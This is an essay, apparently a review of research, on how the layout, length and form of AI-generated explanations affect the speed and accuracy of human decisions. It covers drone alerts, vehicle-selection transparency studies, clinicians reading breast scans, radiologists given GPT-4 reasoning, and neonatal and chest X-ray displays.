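An explanation's layout, as well as its length, can affect how long people take to decide. In *Less or More* (2025), people received recommendations from a language model on very small devices. Unstructured text delayed their choice about 2.4 times as much as a structured explanation that was always visible, but both improved reported understanding by similar amounts. Designers who need to save time can try restructuring an explanation before shortening it.

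### Alerts that leave something out

A spoken alert is harder to skim than text on a screen. Das and colleagues tested their planner, which shortens alerts according to what the listener knows, with 114 people. Participants watched six readings, such as battery and altitude, for each of four simulated drones. These 24 numbers changed every 2.25 seconds, and nothing flashed or turned red when one became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and had three or four problems, and participants had to click on each one.

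A briefing before the scene covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. About half of the participants worked with the planner, and the rest worked with a conventional assistant that named all problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep.

| | Planner | Conventional assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems that participants caught** | | |
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
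| Scenes with a good briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes with a poor briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems late in a scene | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| **Problems that the assistant mentioned** | | |
| Already in the briefing | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Not in the briefing | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late in a scene | 83.2% | 0% |

Almost all of the benefit came in the poorly briefed scenes, where people also responded about half a second sooner. In the well-briefed scenes, the differences in detection and speed could be due to chance. People working with the planner were also better at telling real problems from false ones, so they did not catch more simply by clicking on everything.

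Real participants gained most when they knew least, because the planner spent its time on problems that nobody had told them about. The earlier simulations had predicted the opposite, with listeners gaining most when they already knew most because they could fill in the most missing words.

Participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time, while a listener going only by the words of a short alert would have picked a correct reading 29% of the time. Short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and full ones 2.8 seconds. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a short alert ended, but it ended 1.1 seconds earlier, so they still clicked about half a second sooner.

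By the end of a scene, people had responded correctly to 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. The figure for short alerts is slightly inflated, because one correct click counted as a correct response even when an alert such as "Battery low" referred to two failing batteries. When a short alert covered two problems, people caught both only 70% of the time.

Das and colleagues accept that brevity alone may not explain the planner's advantage, since the planner also chose different problems to mention and different times to speak. Over the 20 scenes, it gave 49 messages, compared with the conventional assistant's 40, and used slightly more speaking time. A rough calculation suggests that the choice of problems could account for much of the difference. Each scene had about 3.5 problems, of which the briefing left out about 2.5 in a poorly briefed scene and 0.9 in a well-briefed one.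 The conventional assistant gave about two full alerts per scene. If it had used them on unbriefed problems first, and the timing had allowed it, it could have mentioned roughly 85% of those problems without shortening any alerts.

To isolate brevity, researchers would need a third assistant that picks problems as the planner does but names each one in full.

People who acted better in the moment did not understand the situation better afterwards. After each scene, participants marked which readings had been critical, and the two groups made similar errors. One participant working with the planner recalled that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Forgetting may not matter to an operator who is done with a problem once she has dealt with it. But a doctor who hands her patients to the next shift has to remember what happened and why, so she may need a fuller account afterwards even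 if short alerts worked well during the emergency.

Participants in this experiment preferred the assistant they performed better with. They rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the conventional assistant in 83.8%, and they found the planner no more demanding or frustrating. However, one participant complained that getting only part of the answer slowed them down.

### Showing more of the system's reasoning

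The drone assistants reported facts, but operators also get advice that depends on a chain of calculations. Researchers who study how people work with machines define transparency as how much a system discloses about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students up to 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The right choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could detect it. It also depended on how much each of these factors mattered for the mission and on conditions such as rain. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

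Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one, in an order that varied between students. The sparse display showed only how heavily the software weighted each factor. The full display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. If the software had failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could see the mistake.

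Students accepted correct advice 91% of the time with the full display and 86% with the sparse one. With the full display, their correct decisions also took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and they rated their workload slightly lower. But they rejected wrong advice hardly any more often, 73% of the time instead of 72%, even though the full display made the mistakes visible. Overall, students got about 87% of missions right with the full display and 83% with the sparse one. They had already got 83% right in practice missions without advice, so even the full display added only a few points.

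Half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These labels were accurate, as highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%. Students paid attention to the labels, but became less likely to catch the mistakes the software was highly confident about. They rejected wrong advice 64% of the time when it was labeled highly confident and 74% when it was labeled somewhat confident. Overall, they did no better than students who never saw the labels.

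A 25-second limit is not very tight when people decide in about 11 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared it with a 12-second limit in a similar task. The shorter limit made people use the advice less accurately and increased their workload. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not make up for the lost time. This overall benefit gives little support to the idea that hurried people need less information.

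Graphs may be why the extra information didn't slow the students down. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants also made faster decisions and reported lower workload when icons and graphs showed more of the software's reasoning. Earlier studies had typically presented such information as text and found slower decisions or no reduction in workload. Those results fit the long reading times for text in the experiment without a time limit.

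Extra information may also be of little use without a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the two separately. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, while extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected the information to help most when people had to decide for themselves.

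A wider review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), broadly favours transparency. The experiments included work on military drones, aircraft, self-driving cars and a nuclear plant, and only two found that transparency increased workload. In six, people had to respond to a system's proposals, and three of these found that people became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Depending on the experiment, responses were faster, slower or unchanged. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which deals with autonomous ships, concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust.

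A later analysis is less encouraging about rejecting wrong advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their group's experiments with uncrewed vehicles. More transparency made people faster and better at accepting correct advice, but not at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the software in general. The pooled analysis deserves more weight on this question because it combines effect sizes, including those from two experiments with no clear gain in accuracy. The 2022 review could compare only the directions of effects because the studies reported their statistics so unevenly. However, all six pooled experiments used much the same task, so other kinds of advice may give different results.

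### Letting people ask for more

Layered displays depend on people opening the next layer when they need it. The same 2025 paper tested this in two new experiments, in which 73 and 88 students could choose between a sparse and a full display for each mission. Opening the full display carried no penalty and caused no delay, but students used it in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second experiment, nearly a quarter of the students never opened it. Being able to choose made them no more accurate than having either display all the time.

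The students sensibly tended to open the full display for missions they considered harder. They rated these missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. But raising the stakes by deducting more from their bonus for a mistake made almost no difference. They opened the display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors behave the same way, a hospital can't count on them to open an explanation just because a mistake would be serious. But the experiments are a weak test of whether choice improves accuracy, because the full display brought no clear gain even when everyone had to use it.

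Extra information can also lead people to check advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the software's advice with a calculator, for a small deduction from their pay. They did this more often for high-risk decisions, where they were also more likely to reject wrong advice. With a more transparent display, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. In one experiment in the 2022 review, airline pilots also checked proposed flight plans less when the system showed more of its reasoning. They may have already found what they needed in the display, or they may have taken the reasons as a sign that somebody had done the checking.

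### From students and simulators to real emergencies

In a simulator, researchers know the right answer and can plant wrong advice whenever they like, which no hospital could do with patients. Simulators are therefore well suited to testing whether a display helps people catch mistakes and to comparing two displays under otherwise equal conditions. They are much less useful for estimating how often trained staff would miss a mistake in a real emergency.

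One reason is that most participants are beginners. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used people who were not experts in the task. In the second of the 2025 experiments with uncrewed vehicles, during the first 50 missions, students seeing the full display did no better than students seeing the sparse one, but during the last 50, students seeing the full display did clearly better. People may have to learn to use an explanation before it helps them, so a short experiment with beginners could underestimate the benefit for staff who use the same display every day. But experienced staff could instead develop shortcuts and stop looking at it.

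The alien puzzles make prior knowledge useless because each alien has its own rules. This suits the experiment, but a doctor brings years of knowledge to a case. She might notice that a lactate value makes no sense for her patient, while a student can't spot that kind of error in an alien's data. She might also recognise a familiar pattern in seconds and never read the explanation.

The few experiments with trained staff suggest that some results carry over. The 2022 review describes three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, with some of this information right beside them. The operators reported lower workload and responded faster to faults. In the third, the automation ran the whole plant, and separate screens displayed explanations of its actions. This brought no benefit, and operators became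 worse at detecting problems, perhaps because they had to watch both the plant and the extra screens. Hospital staff could have the same difficulty if explanations appear in a separate window.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants and domain experts responded similarly to a group of drones that explained their actions. The online participants' median workload was 66 and 72.5 in two simpler scenarios, but 86 and 84.5 when several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. More events also meant more explanations, so either could have caused the extra workload. Both would also increase together in a real emergency.

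Simulators also tend to keep people alert. In the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, the software was wrong in 20% to 25% of missions, and students found out after every mission whether they had been right. A clinical tool may be wrong less often, and a doctor may wait days to learn whether her patient had sepsis. With fewer mistakes to find and slower feedback, she could easily become less watchful than the students, although her training should help her recognise mistakes when she does check the tool's output.

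The pressure is also different. Deciding within 25 seconds is more like treating a cardiac arrest than sepsis, while the queue of aliens is closer to a busy shift. But participants in those experiments were competing for a three-dollar bonus, and nobody interrupted them or asked them to examine a patient while they read. A doctor afraid of harming someone might check more carefully than they did, but a crowded emergency department might not give her the chance.

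## Experiments with clinicians on how much to explain

Two experiments with practising clinicians seem to give conflicting results on whether fuller explanations help. In one, clinicians who read breast scans were less accurate when the software showed them more. In the other, radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting scans, diagnosed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. The difference compared with a short answer was about seven percentage points in both studies, but their designs don't rule out other causes.

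### Four levels of detail on breast scans

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to classify ultrasound images as showing healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists, and the rest had other jobs in breast cancer diagnosis, such as surgery. They judged ten images alone, then four more sets of ten with advice from software that was 81% accurate. Each set came with more information than the one before.

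| Display | What it added | Accuracy | Decision time | Ease of understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The diagnosis, such as "benign tumour" | 73.6% | 1.00 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Probabilities | A probability for each of the three diagnoses | 74.1% | 1.21 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Location | A mark where the software placed the tumour | **66.3%** | 1.03 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Location with confidence | Separate areas of high and low confidence within the mark | **66.8%** | **1.55** | **2.7** | 2.9 |

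These figures come from the paper's statistical model. Times are relative to the label alone, the ratings use five-point scales, and bold marks differences from the label that are unlikely to be due to chance.

Clinicians were more accurate with any of the four displays than with no advice. Adding probabilities to the label did not change their accuracy but led them to rate the software as less accurate. Adding the location mark lowered their accuracy by about seven points, and adding areas of confidence to the mark did not change it further. This most detailed display also slowed decisions by about half, and clinicians found it harder to understand and agreed with its advice slightly less. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the label alone was the best of the four displays.

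The plain location mark is more worrying than the cluttered final display, because the drop in accuracy was harder to notice. Clinicians reported more stress with it, but they decided about as quickly as with the label, found it about as easy to understand, and gave it the highest trust rating by a small margin. A hospital that chose the display its staff trusted most could easily have picked one that made them less accurate.

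A location mark may also be the wrong kind of help for this task. It shows where a lump is, but the clinician has to decide what kind of lump it is. If the software marks healthy tissue, the mark could make a false alarm more believable.

### Fatigue, practice and the images themselves

Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, from less detail to more, and had already judged 30 images when the location marks appeared. Mistakes caused by fatigue could therefore look like harm from the extra detail. Practice could also have improved the clinicians' judgments and hidden some of that harm.

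Accuracy held steady from the label to the probabilities, dropped by almost eight points when the location mark was added, and then stopped falling. Gradual fatigue should lower accuracy a little with each set, so this pattern fits an effect of the location mark better, although people's attention can also lapse suddenly. The slow decisions with the final display are better evidence of a real effect, because practice normally makes people faster and tired participants near the end of an online experiment have good reason to hurry.

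The seven-point drop could also come from the images. With ten images in a set, that is less than one image per clinician. Software with 81% accuracy makes about two mistakes in ten images on average, but it could easily make one mistake in one set and three in another. If all the clinicians saw the same ten images with a given display, one extra mistake that most of them accepted would be enough to produce the drop. Randomizing the order of the displays and which images appeared with each would have dealt with both problems.

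Rejecting the advice took more work than accepting it, because clinicians rated how much they agreed with it and only those who disagreed had to enter their own diagnosis. This was true of all four displays, so it does not explain the differences between them, but clinicians might have relied on the software less if they had been required to enter a diagnosis every time.

### Stress and confidence scores

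Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured mental demand and stress in the same 28 clinicians. Mental demand did not change significantly between displays, and the estimates for all three fuller displays were slightly lower than for the label alone. The paper's discussion describes the final display as more demanding, which contradicts its results. Stress rose clearly only with the plain location mark, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and was lower again with the more detailed final display. One question after every ten images is a crude measure of workload, but the answers give little support to the idea that overload caused the mistakes.

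The companion paper also compared high-confidence advice, where the software's top probability was 90% or more, with low-confidence advice. Clinicians responded sensibly to low-confidence advice by trusting it less, agreeing with it less and taking about 50% longer to decide.

The paper's other conclusion, that high confidence scores led to overreliance and made clinicians less accurate, is much less certain. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence, which was statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which was not. Both can be true only if the low-confidence estimate is about 30 times less precise than the high-confidence one, yet the two are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Two of the numbers were probably swapped. If the significance values were swapped, clinicians did worse mainly when the software reported low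 confidence, perhaps because those images were harder. If the drops were swapped, high confidence was what mainly reduced accuracy. Either way, the comparison is with the label-only images, which everyone had judged earlier, so fatigue could have affected this result too.

### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided order effects in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by giving each explanation format to a separate group and shuffling the cases. The 101 American radiologists in the study had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a few lines of history and one or two CT or MRI images per case. They typed each diagnosis in their own words and had no time limit.

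The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Of these, 24 radiologists got a brief answer, 30 got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and 23 got a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis. The brief answers averaged 63 words and often included a reason or two, although Spitzer and colleagues describe them as having no explanation.

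In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. GPT-4's brief answer was metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a melanoma at the back of the eye. The step-by-step text named ocular melanoma outright and connected it to the blindness, the scans and the spread to other organs. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma and three other conditions, and left out melanoma.

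| | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | **12.2 points** |
| Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

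The ranges cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, following the advice means giving its first diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. The radiologists who saw this reasoning also scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw the brief answer, or about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

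The list and the step-by-step text were about equally long, but radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the list, so length alone cannot explain these results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors choose from it when they should be considering other diagnoses. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases. The correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of them and missing from the list in the other four.

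The gap may be smaller than it looks. Spitzer and colleagues counted radiologists as following the advice if their diagnosis matched it, but did not ask for a diagnosis beforehand, so some may have made the same mistake without the advice. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, and a near miss such as "metastatic carcinoma" is easier to believe than a diagnosis that obviously does not fit.

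Research on sepsis treatment gives another reason to be careful with lists. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients in written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice. Physicians chose one of the treatments the panel rated best 56.3% of the time when the software recommended a single treatment, 47.9% when it offered two or three options, 42.9% when it listed treatments to avoid, and 47.1% with no advice. Only the difference between a single recommendation and a list of treatments to avoid is statistically clear.

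On these difficult cases, always accepting the software's single recommendation would have led to one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. The physicians did much better because they often moved from a poor recommendation to a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Those who saw several options were more likely to pick one of them, whether the options were good or bad. One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians may find it easier to adjust a single suggestion than to look beyond a list of options.

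### How much of the gain came from better advice

When Spitzer and colleagues told GPT-4 to explain its reasoning step by step, its diagnoses also changed. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it answered briefly. The radiologists who read the reasoning therefore had slightly better advice as well as a fuller explanation.

A rough calculation from the published percentages shows that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came almost entirely from cases in which GPT-4 was right. GPT-4's brief answers were right in 75% of cases, and radiologists gave the correct diagnosis in about 89% of those, which contributed about 67 percentage points to the group's overall accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists gave the correct diagnosis in about 92% of those, which contributed about 74 points. The seven-point difference is as large as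 the whole advantage over the brief answer. It arose because GPT-4 was right more often and because radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses more readily.

This is hard to reconcile with Spitzer and colleagues' preferred explanation, that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes. Doctors shown the reasoning accepted far fewer mistakes than those shown the ranked list, but no fewer than those shown the brief answer. The soundness of the reasoning did not seem to matter either. Radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% when it contained errors. If they had been checking the explanations closely, the errors should have made them hesitate, unless they recognised the diagnosis and ignored the explanation.

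Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for the unequal advice. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer. They also compared the formats on only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three or wrong in all three. On these matched cases, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with the brief answer, 95.8% with the ranked list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 77.6% without AI.

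That second analysis is weaker evidence against reasoning than it first appears. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. The analysis therefore provides very little evidence about whether reasoning helps a doctor who has been given bad advice. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the matching removes cases in which the format made a larger difference.

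A hospital would also benefit from the better diagnoses, but it could get them from software that works through a case step by step and shows the doctor only its conclusion. Testing that version with a fifth group would have separated the benefit of better advice from the benefit of reading the reasoning.

The groups were also small enough for a few unusually good radiologists to affect the result. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience, expertise and computer skills, step-by-step reasoning was still 7.0 points ahead of the brief answer, but the difference could now be due to chance. Its lead over the ranked list shrank from 9.7 points to 3.9, which could also be due to chance. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have shown which one they did best with.

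The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, although the radiologists took part in late 2025. With a more accurate model, doctors would have fewer mistakes to catch and more to gain from accepting good advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked lists might then be more suitable, and the list's strong results on the eight matched cases are consistent with that.

### Can both results be right?

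The two studies may not disagree, because the amount of explanation may have had little effect in either. Fatigue or a harder set of images could have caused the drop in the breast study, and better advice could have caused much of the gain in the radiology study. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* also found little effect in an experiment, though it measured whether participants followed the AI's advice, while the other two measured accuracy. Adding an explanation to the AI's suggestions did not make participants follow them significantly more. The suggestions alone may already have persuaded most participants who were open to them, and several participants found the factors listed in the explanations medically implausible.

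If both effects are real, the kind of detail explains them better than the amount does. The breast displays added probabilities and marks, whereas GPT-4's text added reasons that connected the findings to a diagnosis. A radiologist can look for masses in the liver and judge whether they fit a melanoma. She can also confirm that a location mark contains a lump, but not whether the lump is malignant, and she has nothing to look for when given a probability. This pattern is what we would expect from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier. However, the breast and GPT-4 studies also differ in modality and task, so comparing them cannot establish that the reasons made the difference.

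Reasons that doctors can check may still mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then look at a language model's answer with its sources and decide again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and this judgement went with large differences in what they did next:

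| Situation | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 35% | 92% |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive, so those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result shows a weakness in checkable explanations, because a doctor can confirm that a textbook passage agrees with the AI without confirming that the passage applies to her patient.

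AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a radiology news article, describes a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. Higher-quality explanations were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, four of the five readers who saw a well-argued but mistaken diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, accepted it. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

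The simplest account of most of this evidence is that doctors are more willing to accept advice when it comes with good reasons. Giving reasons helps when the advice is usually right, as GPT-4's was in the radiology study, but it is a poor safeguard for a doctor whose main concern is the occasional dangerous mistake.

Reading the reasons also takes time. At 240 words a minute, GPT-4's step-by-step text takes about half a minute longer to read than its brief answer. Spitzer's radiologists could take that extra time because they had no time limit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted in a primary care clinic, the researchers withheld the AI's reasoning from doctors largely because it was too long to review before seeing their patients. They also doubted that the reasoning would have improved the doctors' diagnoses, since the confidence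 it expressed was unrelated to whether the AI was right. They did not test whether it would have helped, and a model's unedited reasoning differs from a 189-word explanation written for a doctor.

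## Experiments with clinicians on text, images or both

The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 read text, while the breast clinicians looked mainly at numbers and marks on an image, so neither study shows which form works better. A few experiments compare the forms directly. The earliest compared ways of showing staff a patient's measurements and involved no AI advice.

### Graphs and written summaries in neonatal intensive care

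Monitors in intensive care units for newborn babies continuously record heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and carbon dioxide. Staff normally see these measurements as a stack of line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a written summary would serve them better. Forty doctors and nurses looked at past cases, half shown as graphs and half as text, and picked suitable actions from a list of 18. Two experts had written the summaries, which described about 40 minutes of measurements without interpreting them.

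Staff picked more of the appropriate actions with the text than with the graphs, and they were just as fast. Most of them still said they preferred the graphs.

Reiter, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* that some of these summaries took several hours to write, so no ward could produce them routinely. The researchers therefore built a program, BT-45, to write summaries automatically. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) compared BT-45's text with graphs and with summaries written by clinical staff. Thirty-five doctors and nurses from a unit in Edinburgh each judged 24 new cases, eight in each form. The researchers varied the form used for each case between participants, so a set of easy cases could not favour one form. Participants had three minutes per case, which was nearly always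 enough.

A participant's score for a case was the share of the appropriate actions they chose minus the share of the inappropriate ones they chose. For example, someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones scored 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

| Form | Average score | Junior nurses' score | Seconds to first appropriate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graphs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 73 |
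| Text by clinical staff | **0.39** | 0.43 | 77 |
| Text by BT-45 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 79 |

The human text did better than both the graphs and BT-45's text. A test of all three forms together narrowly missed statistical significance, but both direct comparisons and an analysis by case were significant. The differences in time could be due to chance. Junior nurses seemed to gain most from the human text, though there were only eight of them and the differences between staff groups were not significant.

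The marking may have favoured the human text. The three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They tried to leave out clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the summaries for it. But clinicians who have a view of what a baby needs could easily mention the measurements that suggest it without meaning to.

### What the software left out

Both summaries were text, so the form alone can't explain why one worked better. Reiter and colleagues found that the two summaries often mentioned different events. BT-45 did about as well as the clinicians in five of the eight kinds of case, including those where the baby needed blood pressure support. It did much worse where the main thing to do was adjust the monitoring equipment (0.22 against 0.59), manage the baby's temperature (0.33 against 0.55) or do nothing (0.43 against 0.61).

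In one of the equipment cases, a sensor gave an implausibly high oxygen reading of about 19 kilopascals. BT-45 correctly treated the reading as a sensor fault, gave it little medical importance and left it out, but staff needed to know about the faulty sensor. The omission also made the rest of the text confusing, because BT-45 reported that oxygen had "suddenly decreased" to 8.1 and then "suddenly decreased" to 9.3, without mentioning the rise in between.

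In a temperature case, BT-45 gave the baby's core and toe temperatures in one paragraph and the later fall in toe temperature in another. The clinicians wrote that the baby "is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe temperature. The facts are nearly the same, but the clinicians connected them in one sentence, so the reader doesn't have to.

The sensor case is a real example of the risk in Horvitz and Barry's method, in which a program's model determines which data matter. A line graph would have shown the spike whether or not the software rated it important. A ward that replaced its graphs with summaries would depend on the writer, human or software, to anticipate every kind of problem.

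*Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (Lin, Trbovich and colleagues, 2019), a later review of 20 studies of intensive care displays, concluded that computerised summaries did not improve decisions compared with line graphs. It cites both neonatal experiments for this, but only the BT-45 experiment supports it. In the 2005 experiment, people wrote the summaries, and decisions did improve.

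The review's meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because it pooled workload ratings rather than decision accuracy and included neither neonatal experiment. More relevantly, newer displays improved decisions in eight of the 11 studies that measured accuracy. Many of these displays were visual, so the neonatal staff might have done as well with a better picture as they did with text. Lin and colleagues suspect that researchers published positive results more readily than negative ones.

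### Chest X-rays with a map, a text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared forms of explanation for AI advice. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. Every X-ray came with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

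Participants saw the AI's suggestion alone for 20 of the X-rays, with a saliency map for another 20, with a text explanation for another 20, and with both the map and the text for another 20. The researchers randomized the order of the four sets and required a three-minute break between them, so fatigue is much less likely to explain the results than in the breast study. They told participants that each set came from a different AI model, although the same image classifier made all the suggestions. The best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

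The text, written by a model trained on radiology reports, could mention a finding's location, size, severity and certainty, while the map showed only which areas had influenced the software. Because the explanations differed in both form and detail, this study, like the others, can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Three experienced radiologists scored the advice and the explanations. For the advice, they decided by majority vote whether the suggested finding was present. For the explanations, they rated on a seven-point scale how much of the information in the map, in the text and in the two together was clinically correct, and the researchers averaged their ratings. A high rating means only that the explanation's content fits the patient's X-ray. The explanation may not describe how the software reached its answer.

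The researchers then divided the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half. With right and wrong advice, this gives four combinations, and they illustrate each with a case:

| Software's suggestion | Advice | Explanations | What happened | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung | Wrong | Worse half | Explanations helped people reject the suggestion | Revealing |
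| Aspiration, food or fluid breathed into the lungs | Right | Worse half | People did worse than with the bare suggestion | Confusing |
| Alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs | Wrong | Better half | Explanations led people to accept the suggestion | Misleading |
| Pneumonia | Right | Better half | Most people were right, especially with text | Convincing |

The atelectasis case shows how explanations are supposed to work. The software suggested a condition the patient did not have, and its reasons did not fit the X-ray, so a doctor who compared them with the image had grounds to reject the suggestion. In the aspiration case, the same kind of checking did harm because the diagnosis was right but the reasons were poor.

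The haemorrhage case is harder to guard against. Radiologists can rate an explanation highly even when the diagnosis is wrong, because a text can accurately describe a white patch on a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who looks for the patch will find it, and may think this confirms the diagnosis. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study faced the same problem with sources that supported a wrong answer.

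Developers therefore can't make explanations safe just by making them more accurate. If every text described the X-ray perfectly, every mistaken diagnosis would come with a misleading explanation, so doctors need explanations that look worse when the advice is wrong.

### How text changed people's decisions

Averaged over all cases, participants were about equally accurate with all four displays. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants were right 7.3 percentage points less often with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less often than with a map alone. They were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with one of the better-rated texts than when it came with no explanation.

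Text also made people more willing to accept correct advice that came with a poor explanation. In those cases they did 6.6 points better with text than with a map, and 5.7 points better than with text and a map together. Overall, they agreed with the software 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text may have seemed assertive or human-like.

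Whether this extra agreement is good depends on how often the software is right. In the experiment, 30% of the advice was wrong, and text alone was 7.3 points worse than the combination on those cases, which is about 2.2 fewer correct answers per hundred cases overall. If the two were equal overall, text alone must have been about 3.1 points better on the other 70%. If people kept these habits, text alone would be about two points ahead of the combination with software that is right 90% of the time, and about two points behind with software that is right half the time.

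The software in this experiment only suggested that findings were present, so every piece of wrong advice was a false alarm. The results show that text can persuade doctors to see a disease that isn't there, but the experiment didn't test whether text can also persuade them to overlook one, which is often the more dangerous mistake.

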